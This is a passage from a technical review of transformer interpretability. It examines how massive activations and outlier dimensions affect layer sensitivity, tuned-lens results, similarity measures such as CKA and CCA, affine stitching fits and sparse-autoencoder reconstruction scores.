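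The *House of Cards* experiment on Llama 3 8B comes closest to separating the effect of the spike from the step-up layer's other effects. Zeroing the few weight rows that write the spike did far more harm than zeroing all the other rows of the same two matrices.

### Do the sensitive layers match the step-up and step-down positions?

In three models, the layers with distinct residual streams match the layers that the model needs most fairly well. Sun, Pickett and colleagues compared the streams at different depths by cosine similarity and found distinct groups of layers at the two ends. These groups roughly matched the layers that were essential to Llama 2 7B. For Qwen3-8B, Garcia's layer-removal tests allow a more direct comparison. The table numbers layers from 1.

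| Model | Layers that stand apart | Type of evidence | Step-up layer | Step-down layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | First two, last two | Similarity groups | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | First four, last one or two | Similarity groups | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | Removal | 7 | 35, 36 |

The similarity groups are the weaker evidence because they could show only where the spike is present, if the spike token's vector dominated the comparison.

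Qwen3-8B is the most informative case, because its step-up layer is about a fifth of the way through the model. A layer that mattered only because it was near the input would probably be lower. These are the costs of removing single layers, again counted from 1:

| Layer removed from Qwen3-8B | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 7 | 73.9% |
| 8 | 9.6% |
| 11 | 6.6% |
| 18 | 2.5% |
| 33 | 11.2% |

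Removing layer 7, the step-up layer, did more than seven times as much damage as removing layer 8. Garcia's replacement test also points to layer 7. It gave no finite distance for three of the 35 neighbouring pairs: layers 1 and 2, 6 and 7, and 7 and 8.

The match is only a correlation, and the step-up layer may have other important functions. Garcia's table also lacks results for removing layers 1, 6, 35 or 36 individually, so it can't show whether layer 7 is the most important layer in the model.

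Llama 3.1 8B is evidence against the spike as a general explanation. Removing layers 3, 4 and 6 raised its perplexity by 490%, while removing layers 10, 11 and 12 raised it by only 39%. If its spike appears in layer 2, as in Llama 3 8B, both removals leave the step-up layer in place, so early layers must also matter for some other reason.

GPT-2 provides even clearer evidence, because it hardly depends on its massive activations, yet removing its first layer is catastrophic. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm jumps in layer 3, but Garcia could copy neighbouring layers over that layer with little effect.

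### The stages-of-inference explanation

The rival explanation is that layers at different depths have different jobs. Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. **Feature engineering.** The next layers work out what the words mean in context.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, many neurons jointly promote plausible next tokens.
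4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers suppress unlikely tokens and settle how confident the prediction is.

On this account, removing the first layer passes raw embeddings to a layer that never received them in training. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding table. A last layer moved to the middle would suppress candidate words before the model had finished generating them. Both failures could occur in a model without massive activations.

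Lad and colleagues support the stages with several measurements. Attention in early layers falls mostly on nearby tokens, and one early head in Pythia-2.8B links the pieces of long words such as "refurbishments". They also trained simple classifiers on each layer's stream to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and these did best in the middle layers. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Neurons that promote particular next tokens become common from the midpoint, and their number peaks at about 85% of the model's depth. After that, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them.

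Lad and colleagues found evidence for the last stage by running each layer in a block of five twice. When the block came from the second half of the model, the predictions became more certain than the original model's. Repeating layers at 80–90% of depth also improved scores on standard tests.

The account has two weaknesses. Lad and colleagues developed it partly to explain why the first and last layers are so sensitive, and they list catastrophic sensitivity to deletion and swapping as a sign of the first stage, so the same swaps aren't independent evidence for it. They also describe the boundaries between stages as approximate, so the account doesn't predict exactly which layer should fail and would not have identified layer 7 of Qwen3-8B in advance.

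The stages explain why GPT-2 needs its first layer even though it does not need its spikes, and why models need their last layer even though almost nothing would change if it failed to cancel a spike. Some failures do not fit neatly with either the stages or the spikes. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that repeating the centre layer of Llama 2 7B pushed the stream out of the range that later layers normally receive. Spikes do not easily explain this, because centre layers add almost nothing to them, and neither do the stages, because the repeated layer was already in the right part of the model.

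### What the tuned lens shows about format

Exchanging layers changes both the input and the computation. A method called the tuned lens isolates the format better because it leaves the model's layers unchanged.

The tuned lens improves on the logit lens, which takes the stream at some layer and passes it to the final normalization and the matrix that scores each token in the vocabulary. In effect, the logit lens skips every remaining layer. It works fairly well in GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read.

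Belrose and colleagues added an affine map for each layer ℓ:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ · h + b_ℓ)

They trained the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to make the resulting predictions match the model's own as closely as possible, leaving the model unchanged. These predictions were much better than those of the logit lens in every model family they tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. Each map stitches one layer to the vocabulary output. Much of what looks like missing computation in the logit lens must therefore be a difference in format that an affine map can correct.

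Belrose and colleagues also measured how the format changes with depth. The covariance matrix of a layer records how much each coordinate of the stream varies and how coordinates vary together. They compared the matrices of two layers, A and B, by

similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖),

which is the cosine similarity of the two matrices when each is written out as a long vector. In Pythia-12B, two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated this comparison. When Belrose and colleagues removed them, the similarity between layers declined smoothly as the distance between them grew.

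This result supports part of each explanation. The outliers create an abrupt boundary near the start of the model, as a step-up layer would. But the format keeps changing after layer 4, and the two coordinates removed from the comparison can't cause that drift. The covariance also often changes sharply at the final layer, as expected if that layer prepares the vocabulary output, though cancelling a spike could also contribute.

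Applying one layer's map to another layer usually increased the loss only slightly when the layers were close together. The increase was larger where the layers' covariances differed more (a rank correlation of −0.78). Maps trained on layers with the outliers did worse on layers without them than the other way round. This may be because a map can learn a constant that offsets the outliers, and this constant becomes an error when they are absent.

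Belrose and colleagues did not report the penalties with the outliers removed, so the smooth drift is evidence about the stream's statistics rather than about what a layer can use. Mapping to the vocabulary output also avoids the hardest part of an exchange, because no later attention or feed-forward blocks have to process the result.

### Can a trained stitch join very low layers to very high ones?

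In image classifiers, the lower layers of one network can be joined to the upper layers of another, even when the networks have different designs. One hybrid in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* (Traft, 2026) combined ResNet-50, which is built from convolutions, with Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer. It came close to the accuracy of the original models on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

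Traft got these results by resizing the image grid and using nonlinear adapters, which are small trained networks rather than affine maps. Such an adapter can perform some of the computation of the layers it bypasses, so its success shows that the upper layers remain usable if given the right input, but not that low and high layers share a format. The experiments also didn't involve text, so they provide little evidence about the spikes and attention sinks of language models.

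Retraining the layers can also repair an exchange. Three more rounds of training on the MNLI data recovered most of the performance BERT had lost when its layers were swapped. Sun, Pickett and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on science questions after skipping some of its layers, which helped when they had skipped less than 30% of the layers and hurt when they had skipped more. Recovery after training is weak evidence about what caused the original damage, because the model could have learned to restore the spike, work without it or redo the missing computation.

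### An experiment to separate the explanations

The exchange studies changed the order of the layers and let the spike change with it. A better experiment would hold the spike fixed. It would first run the intact model and record the first token's vector as it enters each layer. Researchers would then skip or swap layers as before, but before each layer runs, they would replace the first token's vector with the one recorded for that layer.

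Restoring recorded vectors would usually be unfair, because they could carry information that the altered model had failed to compute. The first token is an exception because it can attend only to itself. If every text starts with the same BOS token, that token's vectors are the same for every text. Restoring them provides the later layers with their usual activation spike and attention sink, but no information about the text.

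Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss after the exchange, and L₂ the loss after the same exchange with the first token held fixed. The share of the damage that the restored token repairs is

R = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ − L₀).

R should be close to 1 if the missing spike caused the damage, and close to 0 if the exchanged layers do work that the others can't. A second version could restore only the spike coordinates, to check that the benefit doesn't come from the rest of the vector.

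Qwen3-8B would suit this test because its step-up layer is far from its first layer. Qwen models don't normally use BOS, though, so each text would need an added opening token. Llama 2 7B would be harder to test because it also has a spike at the first full stop or newline, and that token's vector depends on the text before it.

The evidence so far suggests that R would be high for removing layer 7 of Qwen3-8B and low for removing its last layer. R is harder to predict for the first layer. Removing that layer may prevent the spike from forming, but the other tokens would still lack the layer's changes to their embeddings. GPT-2 depends very little on its spikes, so R should be close to 0 for its first layer. A high value there would be strong evidence against the stages account.

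## How do outliers distort measures of similarity?

Many studies compare two models without joining them. They run the same text through both, record the residual streams and calculate a similarity score. A few outliers can almost completely determine this score, and they can push it up or down. The effect depends on the formula and on whether the outliers are massive activations at a few tokens or outlier dimensions at most tokens.

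### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so it is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

A coordinate that is 100 times larger than another in both vectors contributes 10,000 times as much to their cosine similarity. Suppose the vectors of two spike tokens each have an entry of 1,000 in the same coordinate and 4,095 other entries of 1 or −1. Their cosine similarity is at least 0.99, even if every small entry has the opposite sign in the other vector. Changing the 1,000 to 1 in one of the vectors lowers the similarity to at most 0.08, even if all the small entries agree.

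When a study averages cosines over many tokens, a single spike token can't change the average much, but an outlier dimension can, because it is large at most tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which each have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine.

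| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 3% |

In Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word a single fixed vector, the average cosine was 0.13, and the largest coordinate contributed only 3% of it.

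A coordinate with a large but constant value would raise every cosine by a similar amount, and the score would still show which pairs are more alike than others. To check whether the largest coordinate also affected these comparisons, Timkey and van Schijndel removed it, recalculated the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained (last column of the table). In the last layer of XLNet, the new cosines explained almost none of it, so the original score was in effect a measure of one coordinate. In GPT-2, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed but only 23% with several removed. The published figures for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every layer of all four models, probably because of a copying error, so it isn't clear which of the two the 23% belongs to.

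Cosine similarity also depends on a token's position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens at position 0, the start of the input, had an average cosine above 0.99. For tokens at other positions, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. For GPT-2, the high similarity at position 0 fits the finding that the vectors of spike tokens nearly all point the same way.

A coordinate can account for much of the cosine without being important to the model. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the ones that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Macocco and colleagues later found that zeroing the last layer's outlier dimensions substantially harmed Pythia-12B and several other models, so each model has to be tested to learn how important these coordinates are.

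### Standardizing the coordinates

The simplest correction is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this against human similarity ratings for 4,577 pairs of words from four datasets. Standardizing brought the cosines closer to the ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT.

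Other corrections were less reliable. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the outlier dimensions there also vary a lot. Removing the mean and the seven directions with the most variance worked in most layers but gave poor results in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing each vector's entries with their ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardizing.

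The late layers seemed to represent word meaning much worse than the middle ones before the correction, but did about as well or better after it. At least part of an apparent change between layers can therefore come from the measure. However, agreement with human ratings is a test of word meaning and doesn't show that one layer could use another's output.

A coordinate with very high variance can also dominate Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. A constant offset has no effect because it cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. Timkey and van Schijndel found that distances in XLNet's late layers depended almost entirely on one coordinate.

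### Linear CKA

Cosine similarity compares vectors coordinate by coordinate, so it makes little sense for two separately trained models. Linear CKA avoids the problem by comparing the relationships between tokens. Stack the vectors of n tokens as the rows of a matrix X for one model and Y for the other, and subtract the mean of each column. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, defined the score as

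CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating either model's stream, or multiplying it by a constant, leaves the score unchanged.

The effect of outliers is easier to see in terms of principal components. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, starting with the direction of greatest variance, PC1. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i of X and uᵢ the list of the tokens' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then

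CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²).

Since the columns are centered, (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is the squared correlation between two components. A component with variance λ in both models gets a weight of λ², so one with ten times the variance in both gets a hundred times the weight.

Suppose PC1 holds 97% of the variance in both models, and the two PC1s have correlation r. They contribute 0.97²r², or about 0.94r², to the numerator, and the denominator is about 0.94. The score is therefore close to r², and everything else in the two streams can change it by only about 0.06.

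PC1 can dominate with a much smaller share of the variance. The next table assumes that the rest is spread evenly over 100 other directions, which represent the content of the text. PC1 comes from a spike and is uncorrelated with the content.

| Spike | Content | CKA if PC1 holds 50% | CKA if PC1 holds 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same tokens in both models | Unrelated | 0.99 | Above 0.999 |
| In one model only | Identical | 0.10 | 0.003 |
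| At different tokens in each model | Identical | 0.01 | Below 0.001 |

CKA can thus be falsely high when both models spike at the first token, which is common, and falsely low when only one does. It can also be falsely low between layers of the same model. Layers 1 and 3 of Llama 2 7B are on opposite sides of the step-up block, so their CKA could be low even if ordinary tokens hardly changed between them. Two outlier dimensions dominated Belrose and colleagues' covariance comparison in Pythia-12B, which uses a formula similar to CKA's.

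If one layer's residual stream has a spike and another's doesn't, passing vectors between them unchanged may well fail, so a low similarity score isn't always misleading. But it is misleading as evidence about the content of the streams, or about whether an affine map could connect them.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately weighted components by variance. The largest components in their image networks were similar across training runs, so they treated scale as useful information. They tested whether each measure could match a layer in one network to the same layer in another trained from a different random initialization. In a ten-layer image network, CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, while the other linear measures reached at most 45.4%. This is good evidence for CKA when the largest components reflect content, but that assumption fails when the activations contain spikes.

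### One point can decide the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far a few points can lower CKA. Take a centered set of vectors X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the points (at most half) where they are and shift all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

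(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √D.

Here m is the mean of the points left in place, and D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² is roughly the number of directions in which X varies substantially.

CKA subtracts the mean, so shifting every point but one is the same as shifting that one the opposite way. The formula therefore also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 points and D = 100, if the shifted point originally had a typical length, the limit is 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points keep the same relative positions. If the point was already an extreme outlier in X, it holds nearly all the squared length, so D and the limit are both close to 1.

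Davari and colleagues confirmed the drop in a nine-layer image network. They shifted every image in one class in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA quickly fell to zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving one image out of thousands also made CKA collapse, but only after a much larger shift. Such a large shift looks artificial in an image network, but distances like this are ordinary in a language model, where a spike can be thousands of times the typical value.

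They also retrained a network to have high CKA between all its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. The retrained network had moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest, although the training objective didn't specify how to raise CKA. Outliers that develop in training can therefore raise CKA as well as lower it.

Davari and colleagues point out that such a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to it. This is less true of a pre-norm transformer, where a large spike shrinks every other coordinate of the normalized copy. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, since some of the shifts they studied may be rare in practice. They recommend using several measures together.

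### Dominant images and block structure

Outliers had already misled researchers who used CKA on image networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* reported that large networks contain long runs of layers with very similar activations, which show up as bright blocks in a grid of CKA scores. The layers in a block all pass on the same dominant first principal component.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to a small group of images. The images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from a different random initialization. These images had activation vectors that were much longer than those of other images and pointed in similar directions. Removing the 10% of images with the largest values along the first principal component eliminated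 the blocks in all three training runs tested, and in one run removing 1% was enough.

This closely resembles massive activations, in that a few inputs produce very long vectors in one direction and many layers carry them forward. Nonlinear kernels reduced the blocks but did not eliminate them.

The dominant images differed from one image network to another, so the layers inside the blocks looked very different across training runs, and comparing two networks would give a falsely low similarity score. In language models, the first token is more often the dominant one, so comparing two of them could give a falsely high score. This is a prediction from the formula, since none of these experiments tested language models.

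Ordinary CKA also rises when the vectors have many coordinates and the sample is small, even if the data are random. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 examples with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns, and found that a debiased version of CKA correctly detected no similarity. This correction doesn't solve the outlier problem, because Nguyen and colleagues had used an unbiased estimator and still saw the blocks.

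### CCA and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores scale altogether. It looks for a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's that correlate as strongly as possible, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If X has p coordinates and Y has at least as many, the average squared correlation is

R²(CCA) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p.

This score is the double sum from CKA without the variances, so a direction with 97% of the variance counts as much as one with 0.001%. Changing a single token's vector changes at most one dimension of the space that the columns of X span, so it can change the score by at most 1/p. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, one spike could change it by at most about 0.0002.

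CCA also suits testing whether an affine map could join two models, because it gives a perfect score to any two models related by an invertible affine map. Because of this tolerance, CCA can't distinguish one model from another if the sample has no more tokens than the stream has coordinates, so a comparison of 4,096-dimensional streams needs far more than 4,096 tokens. CCA also gives directions that are mostly noise the same weight as important ones. In Kornblith and colleagues' image networks, the version of CCA that averages the squared correlations matched layers correctly only 10.6% of the time. When they repeated the test on transformers, every measure they tried passed, and this version did slightly better than most of the others.

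Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) is meant to remove noise before applying CCA. It keeps just enough principal components to reach a chosen share of the variance, often 99%. Choosing components by variance lets the outlier affect the score again. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance and the threshold is 95%, SVCCA keeps only PC1 and discards all the content. The score then depends on a single correlation, as with CKA.

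Raising the threshold to 99% forces SVCCA to keep enough other components to supply two more percentage points, which is two-thirds of the remaining variance. If that remaining variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, SVCCA keeps 67 of them, and PC1 becomes one of 68 equally weighted components. A small change in the threshold can therefore take the score from depending only on the outlier to barely depending on it. Studies that use SVCCA on language models should report how many components they kept.

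Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the components but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original activations. Outliers should affect it less than they affect CKA, because its weights grow with the size of the activations rather than with the square of their variance.

### Nearest neighbours and distance rankings

Another family of measures asks whether each token has the same neighbours in both models. Let N_X(i) be the k tokens nearest to token i in one model, and N_Y(i) the k nearest in the other. The mutual nearest neighbours score is the average overlap:

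MNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Outliers can distort measures that compare tokens' nearest neighbours if the neighbours are chosen by dot product. The dot product grows with a vector's length, so an extremely long vector has a large dot product with every token on its side of the origin. It becomes a "hub" that appears in the neighbour lists of many unrelated tokens. Euclidean distance avoids this problem because a distant point is not close enough to other tokens to be their neighbour.

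Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, tested how outliers affect similarity measures by moving 2% of the points in a dataset and comparing the result with the original. They used 1,000 artificial points and 10,000 activations from an image transformer. As the outliers moved farther away, mutual nearest neighbours and CKA both fell almost to zero, although 98% of the points hadn't moved. SVCCA and PWCCA fell less.

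In the artificial data, moving 2% of 1,000 points in random directions creates only 20 outliers, but about half of them should have a positive dot product with any given point. If k is 10, that can be enough to fill the point's whole list of neighbours. In a language model, a sample of many short texts contains many first tokens, whose spikes could let them fill the lists in the same way. Scaling every vector to the same length would prevent this, but the dot product would then be the cosine, which outlier dimensions can dominate.

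Soares and colleagues propose a measure based only on the order of distances. Their Triplet Similarity Index is the share of randomly chosen triplets for which two models agree on whether the second or third point is closer to the first. Unrelated data score about 0.5, whatever the sample size or number of coordinates.

Changing a few points can affect only the triplets that include them. With 20 outliers among 1,000 points, about 94% of triplets contain none, so two otherwise identical datasets score at least 0.94. A single spike token in a text of 1,000 tokens could change the index by at most 0.003. This bound is much less useful for outlier dimensions, because they affect most tokens and therefore most triplets. If one coordinate determines nearly all the distances, as in XLNet, it also determines their order. Standardizing first would be a sensible precaution.

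*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) responds to the doubts about CKA differently, by modifying the measure to account for the curved, lower-dimensional surface on which high-dimensional data often lie. Neither proposal has yet replaced CKA in studies that connect language models.

### Comparing RWKV and Pythia layer by layer

A comparison of two language models shows how far two measures of similarity can disagree. *NinaXander* compared every layer of RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent language model, with every layer of Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer. Both models have 32 layers, a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, and the same tokenizer. The 1,024 comparisons used the residual streams without standardizing the coordinates.

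For each pair of layers, the study also fitted a linear map from one to the other and calculated R², the share of the target layer's variance that the map reproduces.

| | Linear CKA | Fitted R² |
|---|---|---|
| Average for layers with the same number | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Average for all other pairs | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| RWKV layers best matched by the Pythia layer with the same number | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

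The two models have almost no similarity as measured by CKA, but a linear map can predict nearly any layer from any other, with R² ranging from 0.62 to 0.94. These results are consistent because a linear map can enlarge or shrink directions before comparing them, while CKA uses their original sizes.

The R² values are also too high. The study measured them on the same 22,400 tokens used to fit the maps, and says that this easily inflates them. An ordinary least-squares fit with 4,096 coordinates would give an R² of about 0.18 even if the inputs were random and unrelated to the target. A few high-variance directions could raise R² further, since R² also gives such directions more weight.

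Of the 32 RWKV layers in the CKA grid, 14 were most similar to Pythia's first layer and 12 to its last. Outliers could explain this pattern. If Pythia's middle layers contain spikes that RWKV lacks, or has at other tokens, their CKA with any RWKV layer would be close to zero. Pythia's first layer, and perhaps its last, would then have the highest CKA only because the middle layers' CKA was so low.

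But the two models' residual streams may be most alike near the input and the output because both models receive the same tokens and predict the same next token. The last layer may also have outliers, since the larger Pythia-12B has outlier dimensions there. *NinaXander* did not test whether outliers caused the low scores.

They could do so with little extra computation, because they had already calculated the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate for their adapter, the trained network that joins the two models. Recalculating the grid with standardized coordinates, and again without the first token of each text, would distinguish between the two explanations. If outliers are responsible, CKA should rise in the middle layers, and fewer RWKV layers should best match the layers at either end of Pythia.

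## How do outliers distort the fitting and scoring of an affine map, and which corrections help?

With enough text and no restrictions on an affine map between two residual streams, least squares fits ordinary coordinates about equally well whether or not others are enormous. Outliers distort the fit when it is restricted, or when spikes occur at different tokens in the two models. They distort scores more easily, because a map can score almost perfectly while missing much of the content variance (the variance outside PC1, the direction of greatest variance).

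### Why scale doesn't matter in an unrestricted fit

Let xₜ be the vector of token t in the sending model and yₜ its vector in the receiving model. Least squares chooses the matrix P and the offset b that minimize

Σₜ ‖P · xₜ + b − yₜ‖².

Write x̄ and ȳ for the average vectors. If the sample has more tokens than coordinates and no coordinate is an exact combination of the others, there is one solution:

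P = C_yx · C_xx⁻¹ and b = ȳ − P · x̄,

where C_xx = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ − x̄)ᵀ and C_yx = Σₜ (yₜ − ȳ)(xₜ − x̄)ᵀ.

If we multiply one coordinate of the sending stream by 1,000 and refit the map, the matching column of P is divided by 1,000 and every prediction stays the same. If we multiply coordinate k of the receiving stream by 1,000 instead, row k of P and entry k of b also grow by a factor of 1,000. Coordinate k may then account for almost the whole loss, but the other rows don't change, because each row is a separate regression.

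The same is true of applying any invertible matrix to either stream. So rotating, standardizing or whitening the data before the fit and undoing the transformation afterwards gives exactly the same map.

### Where distortion enters

Ridge regression adds γ‖P‖² to the loss, which keeps the entries of P small and stabilizes the fit when data are scarce. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), for example, used it to map each layer's activations to the model's input embeddings and to its final-layer activations. Along a principal component of the sending stream with total squared variation sᵢ, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficients by sᵢ / (sᵢ + γ), so it barely changes the coefficients along large components but can shrink those along small ones almost to zero.

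Suppose PC1 holds 97% of the variance in both streams, 100 content directions share the rest equally, and γ is set to 0.1% of the total variance. The fitted map then keeps 99.9% of the correct coefficient for PC1 but only 23% for each content direction, so it misses 59% of the content variance even if a perfect map exists. Without the spike, γ would be 0.1% of a much smaller total, and the map would miss less than 1%. Choosing γ by the error on held-out text would avoid most of the problem, unless the receiving model's spikes were hard to predict and dominated that error.

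**Early stopping.** Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along component i by 1 − ηsᵢ, where η is the learning rate. If η exceeds 2/s₁, the error along PC1 grows. In the same example with η = 1/s₁, one step fits PC1, but after 1,000 steps the map still misses 54% of the content variance. Adam should help when the spike lies along single coordinates, because it adjusts the step size for each entry of P separately.

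The output of an affine map of rank r can vary along only r independent directions. Least squares chooses the directions in which the predictable part of the target varies most, so the first is usually a spike. Using one direction on the spike hardly matters if r is 64, but someone who keeps just enough directions to reach 95% of the variance might keep only the spike.

Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, showed that a direction's variance can be a poor guide to how much it matters to a model's predictions. In GPT-2 Small's final layer, two directions account for 90% of the variance. Keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions, which account for about 99%, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269.

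Other terms in the loss can make the scale of the coordinates matter. Chen and colleagues trained maps in both directions at once, with a penalty that pushed each map towards being the inverse of the other. This penalty ties the rows of the matrices together, so large coordinates can affect the fit of small ones.

### Spike tokens as high-leverage points

A token's leverage measures how much its own target determines the prediction for it:

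ℓₜ = 1/n + (xₜ − x̄)ᵀ C_xx⁻¹ (xₜ − x̄),

where n is the number of tokens. If yₜ changed by some vector δ, the prediction for token t would change by ℓₜ · δ. A single spike token far from all the others has a leverage close to 1, so the map must match its target almost exactly. When many tokens share nearly the same spike vector, they share a leverage of about 1 along the spike direction, and the map matches the average of their targets.

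This does little harm if both models spike at the same tokens. Spike vectors are nearly constant, so the map only has to turn one fixed direction into another. It can no longer use the small values that ordinary tokens have along the sending model's spike direction, so it loses about one direction out of thousands. Apart from this loss, the fit is close to what researchers would get by leaving out the spike tokens.

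A large difference in spike size could make this problem worse. To turn a spike of 100 into one of 5,000, the map must multiply it by 50. An ordinary fluctuation of 1 in the sending model's spike coordinate would then add 50 to the receiving model's spike coordinate, unless other coordinates cancelled it.

### When the models spike at different tokens

Spikes are most likely to match between models at the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that almost any token spikes in that position, while punctuation marks spike in some models but not in others.

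If only the sending model spikes at a token, the map can give the spike direction almost no weight, which again loses the use of about one direction. If only the receiving model spikes, the map must produce a huge value from features of ordinary size. To do this, it needs a linear detector for the tokens where the receiving model spikes, and multiplying the detector's output by the size of the spike also multiplies its errors.

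Let zₜ be 1 at the receiving model's spike tokens and 0 elsewhere. When least squares predicts z, the average prediction at spike tokens minus the average at other tokens equals R², the share of variance it explains. If R² is 0.9, the predicted gap between spike tokens and the rest is on average 10% too small. Most of the squared error can fall on ordinary tokens. At this R², with a spike of 1,000 at 1% of tokens, the typical error at an ordinary token could be about 30, where the coordinate's usual value might be around 1. The regressions for the other coordinates are unaffected, but normalization spreads the error to them. In a stream of 4,096 such coordinates, an error of 30 in one shrinks every other entry of the normalized copy by about 9%.

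The hardest case is when the sending model has nearly identical vectors at two tokens and the receiving model does not. Llama 2 7B spikes at the first token and at the first full stop, while Llama 2 13B spikes only at the first token. An affine map from the smaller model to the larger one must either magnify the slight differences between the two spike vectors or produce outputs somewhere between their two targets. If both kinds of token were equally common in the sample and the map ignored those differences, it would output the average of the targets, which is half a spike, at both tokens. Half a spike is still large enough to dominate the vector after normalization, so the full stop might act as an attention sink in the larger model. This is an algebraic argument rather than an experimental result.

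### How a high score can hide a poor map

The usual score for a fitted map is also R², calculated over the whole receiving stream. Split each token's error into a part along the receiving model's PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Let E₁ and E_c be the total squared errors in the PC1 and content parts, and V₁ and V_c the corresponding variation in the stream. Then

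1 − R²_total = (E₁ + E_c) / (V₁ + V_c).

Writing w = V₁ / (V₁ + V_c) for the PC1 share gives

R²_total = w · R²_PC1 + (1 − w) · R²_content.

If w is 0.97 and the map reproduces PC1 perfectly, a reported R² of 0.99 means that R²_content is only 0.02 / 0.03, or about 0.67. A map that reproduced PC1 but predicted the average for everything else would score 0.97. The ridge example, which missed 59% of the content variance, would score 0.98 by the same arithmetic.

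Averaging R² over coordinates instead of weighting them by variance would limit the spike's effect on the score, because only a few of the thousands of coordinates contain it. But this average depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the stream could spread the spike over all of them and make it dominate the score again.

### The measured case: sparse autoencoders

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the gap between total and content scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept. Unlike a stitch, which predicts one model's vector from another's, an SAE reconstructs its own input.

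They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text for each. Each SAE had four times as many features as the stream had coordinates and could use at most 64 features per token. The table gives the SAEs' results on new text for nine of the models.

| Model | PC1 share | Total variance missed | Content variance missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
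| GPT-2 Small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
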